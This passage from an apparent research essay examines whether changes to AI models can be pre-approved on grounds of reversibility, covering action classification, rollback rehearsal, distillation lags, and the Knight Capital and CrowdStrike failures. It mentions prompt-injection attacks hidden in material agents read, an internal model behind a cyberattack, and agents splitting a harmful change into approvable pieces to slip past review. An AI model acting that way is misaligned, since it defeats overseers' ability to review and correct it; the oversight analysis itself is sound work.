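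The argument works best for an ability that is already public. If several free models can write convincing fraudulent emails, another model that is no better at it gives criminals almost nothing new. The small model in the reviewer's original example was like this, so applying a strict reversibility rule to it wasted her time.

The argument fails for the first release of an ability, especially if defenders could use the time before others catch up. Suppose attackers with a new ability would cause 10 units of harm a month at first, but only 2 once defenders have had the same ability for four months and used it to fix weaknesses. Suppose also that an equally capable open model will appear in four months whatever the developer does.

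| Developer's choice | Harm in months 1–4 | Harm in months 5–8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Withhold them from everyone | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Withhold them from the public but give defenders access | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Withholding the weights prevents 40 units of harm if defenders use the lead time, but only 8 if they don't. Delaying a proposal for review is likewise worth much less if nobody reads it in the meantime.

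Giving defenders access to AI models can be harder than it sounds. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with leading hosted models, the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, on its own servers. This let the staff analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and kept the stolen credentials out of other companies' systems. A fair assessment of publishing weights should count this benefit. But the defenders managed with a model that was already available, so the case doesn't show that every new ability should be public at once.

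The four-month estimate is also a weak basis for approving a particular release. It compares models in general, and a specific ability, such as designing a pathogen, might spread faster or slower. The gap between open and closed models may also depend on what developers do. If open models catch up partly by training on closed models' answers, tighter limits on this practice, known as distillation, could lengthen the gap. If every developer justifies publication by predicting that someone else will publish soon, the prediction may come true only because they all acted on it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI predicted that many other models, including open ones, would soon have comparable abilities. That prediction is a good reason to strengthen defences now, but an early release could still cause harm.

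Comparing each release with the best public model can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose the best open model succeeds at 40% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and each new release improves on the last by 2 percentage points. Every developer could truthfully say that it had added very little, yet after ten releases the success rate would be 60%. Also comparing each release with a fixed earlier model, as the FDA recommends for medical devices, would reveal the increase.

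### Measuring how an ability spreads

Better measurements could settle much of this dispute. For published weights, a developer or hosting site could record how many times they were downloaded in the first hour, day and week, when the first repost appeared, and how many modified versions followed. If the first repost usually appears within half an hour, a developer can't count on a takedown to limit the harm.

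Independent testers could keep a private set of tasks for a specific ability and try each new open model on it. If a closed model solves 60 of 100 tasks in March and the first open model to match it appears in July, the lag for that ability is four months. Testers could then compare the lags for abilities that developers offered to the public with the lags for those they restricted to a few trusted users. A longer lag for the restricted abilities would suggest that restriction slows their spread, though developers may restrict the abilities that would be hardest to copy anyway.

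Developers could test how many answers it takes to distill a skill from their own models. They would start with a base model that lacks the skill, train separate students on 10,000, 100,000 and one million answers from the same teacher, and measure how much of the teacher's advantage each student gained. If 100,000 answers were enough to transfer most of a dangerous skill, and the developer expected a determined competitor to collect 50,000 a day, the developer would have about two days to roll back the model before most of the skill could be copied. A release plan that relied on a week of observation before any rollback would then be too slow, even though the model had never left the developer's servers.

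## Whether changes can be sorted in advance and the way back tested

A developer that may have only two days to withdraw a model needs to know before release that it can. It has to classify the change correctly, and the rollback has to work when someone orders it. Nobody seems to have published a test of either for model changes. The closest evidence on classification concerns the actions of AI agents, and some of the best-documented rollback failures come from ordinary software.

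### Five classes for agents' actions

Waghmare and Sufi, who set out the three conditions for restoration, published a scheme in November 2026 that sorts the actions of tool-using agents by how fully the agent could undo them.

| Class | Effect of the action | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Changes nothing, as when the agent reads a file | Act freely |
| Restorable | The agent can bring back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
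| Compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without permission |

They applied the scheme to 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. They labelled 333 tools as having no effect. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable, so a rule that pre-authorized only restorable actions would cover about 15% of the tools that change something.

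Toolmakers can attach hints about whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy anything and whether it reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi used a fixed formula to convert these hints into classes, then compared the classes with their own labels for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. The classes and labels differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. Some differences were unavoidable because the hints cannot express compensation. But an agent relying on the hints would have skipped approval for 20 tools that required it under the labels, and requested it for 41 that did not. Waghmare and Sufi had labeled ten of the tools with read-only hints as irreversible. A model developer runs the same risk if it accepts the proposing agent's description of a change.

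The labels may be wrong too. They are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance, and only Sufi, one of the two authors, checked a sample of 150. Sufi rated 148 of these, agreeing with 75 labels, choosing a stricter class for 67 and choosing a looser one for six. For 139 of the ratings, Sufi approved AI suggestions in batches, so the check was not independent.

Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. Sufi agreed with 58 of the 68 rated labels at the two ends (no effect and irreversible), but with only 17 of the 80 in between. Sufi agreed with just one of the 31 restorable labels. This is a serious problem for the reversibility rule, because the rule would pre-authorize restorable changes. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders might see the result, who could carry out the recovery and whether to count possible failures. A developer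 could reduce these differences by writing its assumptions into the standing approval, for example that customers may see a new model's answers for up to a week.

Reversibility can also depend on circumstances that a label leaves out. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text. Reopening the tabs recovered plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from a formatted editor. *Revisable by Design* (2026) instead gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which it treats as a property of the tools' configuration, known before the task begins. This assumption may be reasonable in a closed system, but it is doubtful wherever other people or programs can intervene.

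*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that works out the steps needed to reverse an action and presents them for inspection before anyone approves the action. This approach seems better suited to model changes because engineers can check and rehearse a list of steps, which they can't do with a label.

### How the classes performed as a gate

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether their classes would have stopped harmful actions. Using records of 2,158 agent runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, they calculated where different rules would have required approval. In some runs, an attacker hid instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these to a particular action.

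| Rule | Linked actions caught, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility gate with backups of some files | 29 | 1,903 |
| Reversibility gate, web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The gate caught all 29 actions because it classed web visits as possible leaks. An agent can send data out inside the address it requests. When the researchers classed web visits as ordinary reading, the gate did no better than the simple read/write rule. The improvement therefore came from this one judgement about outside effects, and the finer classes added nothing.

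The gate also didn't reduce approval requests in harmless runs, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. This result counts against a reversibility rule, since the main attraction of such a rule is saving time. The high-severity rule needed 43% fewer approvals than the read/write rule but caught half as many of the linked actions. Backups avoided only one request in the harmless runs, because few of the recorded actions qualified for them. They could avoid more requests for model changes, since a developer can nearly always keep the old weights.

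The study is a small preprint about tools, and the replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. To test the idea on model changes, several reviewers could label 100 past changes without seeing each other's answers or any AI suggestions. Engineers could then roll back a sample of those changes on an isolated copy and compare the results with the labels.

If an AI model does the sorting, it may share blind spots with the agent that proposed the change. Ghanem suggests measuring this by dividing the share of the agent's own mistakes that the sorter misses by the share it misses of mistakes from other sources. A ratio of 1 indicates that the two fail independently. For example, if an agent wrongly describes 5% of its changes as reversible, and the sorter misses 40% of these mistakes but only 10% of similar ones that people plant as a test, the ratio is 4. For every 1,000 proposals,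 20 mistakes would then go undetected, instead of the five that the test would suggest.

### Undoing the wrong work

A rollback can restore the earlier state exactly and still do damage. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in every trial. A safer method compared the original file, the agent's version and the current one, and removed only the agent's edit. If the colleague had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

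They found a similar problem with Git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their code. They had labelled a commit, a saved set of changes, as restorable because a documented command reverses it. But running that command during an unfinished merge of two lines of work restored the files and lost the record of the merge. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, stepping back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the current history instead of the agent's.

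A model developer could make either mistake. Suppose an agent fine-tunes a chatbot on Monday, causing it to misstate delivery dates, and on Wednesday an engineer fixes a security hole in the safeguards. On Friday, the developer restores the version saved on Monday morning before the fine-tune, including its prompts and safeguards. This removes the fault but reopens the hole. If the developer instead goes back only one version, the hole reopens and the fault remains. A rollback test should therefore check that the fault is gone and that later improvements remain.

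### A rollback that made things worse

In 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, removed new code during an emergency and increased the damage, according to the US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013).

Knight's software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The company had written new code for a trading programme that began on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, and never retested Power Peg.

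A Knight technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. Flagged orders reaching that server activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders without a limit. While staff looked for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC doesn't estimate how much of the loss came from removing the new code. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

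The old code had been harmless for years because Knight no longer used the flag that activated it. By 1 August, new orders carried the flag, so the earlier version was no longer safe. Old model weights carry the same risk when run with newer tools and prompts. Knight could have discovered the problem by restoring the old code on one isolated server and sending it a flagged order, though a rehearsal with old test orders would probably have missed it.

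The SEC also criticized Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting it would have kept new trades from adding to the losses while staff looked for the cause. Developers should therefore rehearse stopping a model separately from restoring an older one, and decide beforehand who may order each.

### A withdrawal that didn't reach the broken machines

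CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a routine update that crashed Windows machines, and it withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices.

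The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the faulty file. Some of the others recovered after a restart, but many crashed again before they could download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers to start these machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand, which could require a recovery key if the machine was encrypted. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows installations of its software were online again by 29 July. The rollback took little more than an hour on the company's own servers, but repairs to customers' machines went on for days. *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that criminals also exploited the confusion with phishing messages.

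CrowdStrike had sorted its changes in advance. It released new versions of its software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It treated this update as configuration data, which it did not release in stages. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked.

Those successes were weak evidence because none of them had used the faulty part of the system. The update type defined 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier updates and tests accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never tried to read it. The July update required a particular value there, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing input. An automated check had approved the update on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be present. IT departments use a history of successful changes to decide that a change is standard, but that history covers only the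 conditions those changes have met.

A hosted model is easier to recover. The risk is closer to CrowdStrike's if a model runs on customers' phones or in their cars, or if the agent being changed also operates the tools that would restore the old version. The developer then needs a way to recover that works even when the changed system doesn't. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to release these updates in stages, give customers more control and test rollback.

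### How much a rehearsal can prove

Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends testing rollback every quarter. To test this for a model, engineers could restore an older versioned bundle on an isolated copy of the current system and send it recent customer requests. They would record how long each step took, whether the tools still worked and whether any data or safeguards added since the older version had disappeared. Some rehearsals should start from a broken system, with the usual deployment tools unavailable, because a real emergency may start that way.

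Successful rehearsals support only a limited claim about reliability. If n independent rehearsals all succeed, the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 0.05^(1/n). In the earlier example where a failed rollback left a loss of 100, rollback had to succeed more than about 56% of the time. Six successful rehearsals would establish that with 95% confidence, but they would take a year and a half at one per quarter.

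When a failed rollback left a loss of 10,000, the required success rate was about 99.6%. Showing that rollback meets this rate would take about 750 successful rehearsals, or almost 190 years at the same pace. Automation could make rehearsals much faster, but 750 similar ones could all miss the same fault, as CrowdStrike's tests did. Rehearsal can therefore justify standing approval when the possible loss is moderate, but it is much weaker support when failure could be catastrophic.

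### Ten changes under three rules

The table applies the three rival rules to ten typical changes. The reversibility column assumes that rollback has been tested and that minor residue is acceptable. The declared scope and severity column assumes that the developer has agreed limits and tests beforehand, much as in an FDA change control plan. In the fresh-evidence column, automated tests decide low-impact changes, as in Lonkar. "Review" means case-by-case review.

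| Change | Reversibility | Declared scope and severity | Fresh evidence each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a prompt's wording | Pre-authorize | Pre-authorize | Automated tests |
| Looser safeguard threshold | Pre-authorize | Review | Review |
| Adapter fine-tune for customer support | Pre-authorize | Pre-authorize if it passes the agreed tests | Automated tests, with review of unclear results |
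| Training run without tools | Pre-authorize if the outputs stay isolated | Pre-authorize below a set size | Automated tests before use, and a safety case for the largest runs |
| Training run with internet access | Review | Review | Review |
| Internal deployment to research agents | Pre-authorize | Review | Review |
| Public hosted release of a new model | Pre-authorize a small first stage | Review | Review |
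| Training a successor on the model's outputs | Review | Pre-authorize if the data pass the agreed filters | Automated tests of the successor |
| Publishing weights | Review | Review, unless equally capable weights are public | Review |
| Deleting an old checkpoint | Review | Pre-authorize if other good versions remain | No new behaviour to test |

The rules broadly agree about prompt wording, customer-support fine-tunes, both kinds of training run and most cases of publishing weights. AWS also puts minor prompt edits in its lowest risk tier, which requires only automated checks. It puts changes to safeguards and models in its highest tier, where technical and business leaders must approve them. If a fine-tune counts as a model change, AWS is stricter about it than any of the three rules. AWS provides no data to support its tiers, but it warns that requiring human approval for everything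 encourages staff to bypass the process.

The reversibility rule fails for the looser safeguard threshold in the same way as it did for the earlier fine-tune that removed a model's refusals. A stricter threshold could have standing approval, as in Soni's system, as long as the developer watches for more harmless requests being blocked.

Internal deployment to research agents seems to meet all three conditions for restoration on the first day, but the agents immediately start writing code and training data. If they make 2,000 code changes a day, engineers who discover a fault after a week will have 14,000 changes to trace. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was also internal. A person should therefore review what the agents will have access to before they start.

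Whether standing approval should cover public hosted releases is disputed, and the answer depends on how much the new model differs from the old one. For a modest update that has passed its tests, standing approval can sensibly cover a small first stage. If the new model is substantially more capable, even a small group of users could do serious harm before the developer withdrew it, so reviewers should see test results before the release begins.

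The reversibility rule is the strictest about training a successor on a model's outputs. This seems justified, because subliminal learning might pass on a fault that both the data filters and the successor's tests miss. The reviewer can check, without reading the examples, that the developer kept a full checkpoint beforehand and can trace which outputs were used in the training.

Deleting a checkpoint can remove a way to undo other changes, although it isn't strictly a model change itself. A strict reversibility rule would require a review for each of the 200 checkpoints deleted after one long training run, and nearly all of those reviews would be pointless. The developer could let an agent delete checkpoints as long as at least two versions remain that the developer has practiced rolling back to, and require a person to approve any deletion that would leave fewer.

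### Three repairs to the reversibility rule

Some of the rule's mistakes come from misjudging what the developer can undo, and three repairs would make these less common. The repairs wouldn't help with the looser threshold, because that change is easy to recognize and quick to reverse. Only a limit on severity would send it to a reviewer.

One fix is to treat any unrecognized change as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi do this with unfamiliar tool calls and argue that assigning a call to a less strict class should require positive evidence. For example, a database command that begins with the word SELECT usually only reads data, but it can also trigger a function that changes something. Similarly, the absence of the word "safeguard" from a proposal doesn't prove that a fine-tune leaves the safeguards alone. The developer should have to confirm each condition of the standing approval, including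 that the backup exists. If the saved checkpoint fails its checksum, the fine-tune should lose its approval.

This default creates extra work. If 5% of 1,000 weekly proposals fit no approved description, people have to review 50 a week. Staff may then be tempted to write broader descriptions, which would defeat the purpose of the default. It would be better to identify which unrecognized changes recur and write a narrow description for each after a person has reviewed several examples.

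Standing approval should also lapse when the change can no longer be undone. Suppose a new chatbot version converts customers' stored memories to a new format, and the developer plans to delete the old copies after 30 days. If a reviewer needs five days to decide and a rollback takes two, the system should notify her by day 23. The developer should keep the old copies until she decides. Automatic rollback would be a worse default because it could erase information that customers had added since the change.

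Often, some event makes a change harder to undo before any fixed deadline arrives. A training run becomes harder to undo once another model trains on its outputs, and a hosted release becomes harder to undo as competitors collect the model's answers. The standing approval should name such events and require software to monitor for them. For instance, if a competitor would need an estimated one million answers to copy a skill, the developer could require a decision on whether to roll back after the model has given 500,000 answers that demonstrate it. Some changes become harder to undo too gradually for this method, as when users come to rely on a model's manner. In those cases, a date chosen in advance may be the best substitute.

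The remaining fix is to separate an irreversible step from the larger change that contains it. Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by its most serious effect, so a single irreversible step makes the whole action irreversible. This is safe but can waste a reviewer's time. An agent might propose to train a new model, serve it to 1% of customers, convert their stored memories to a new format and delete the old weights. The developer could pre-authorize the training and the small release, keep the memories in both formats for a month, and require a person's approval only for deleting the old weights and the old copies of the memories.

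Splitting a change can also hide what its parts do together. Each part of the GPT-4o update looked beneficial, and many of the steps taken by OpenAI's long-running model looked acceptable one at a time. An agent could divide a harmful change into pieces that each qualify for standing approval. The reviewer should therefore see the whole plan even when she decides on only one step. Software can help by tracking earlier steps. Waghmare and Sufi's gate, for example, treats sending data out as irreversible once an agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. Similar software for model changes could require review of any new outside access for a model if an agent had loosened that model's safeguards earlier that week.
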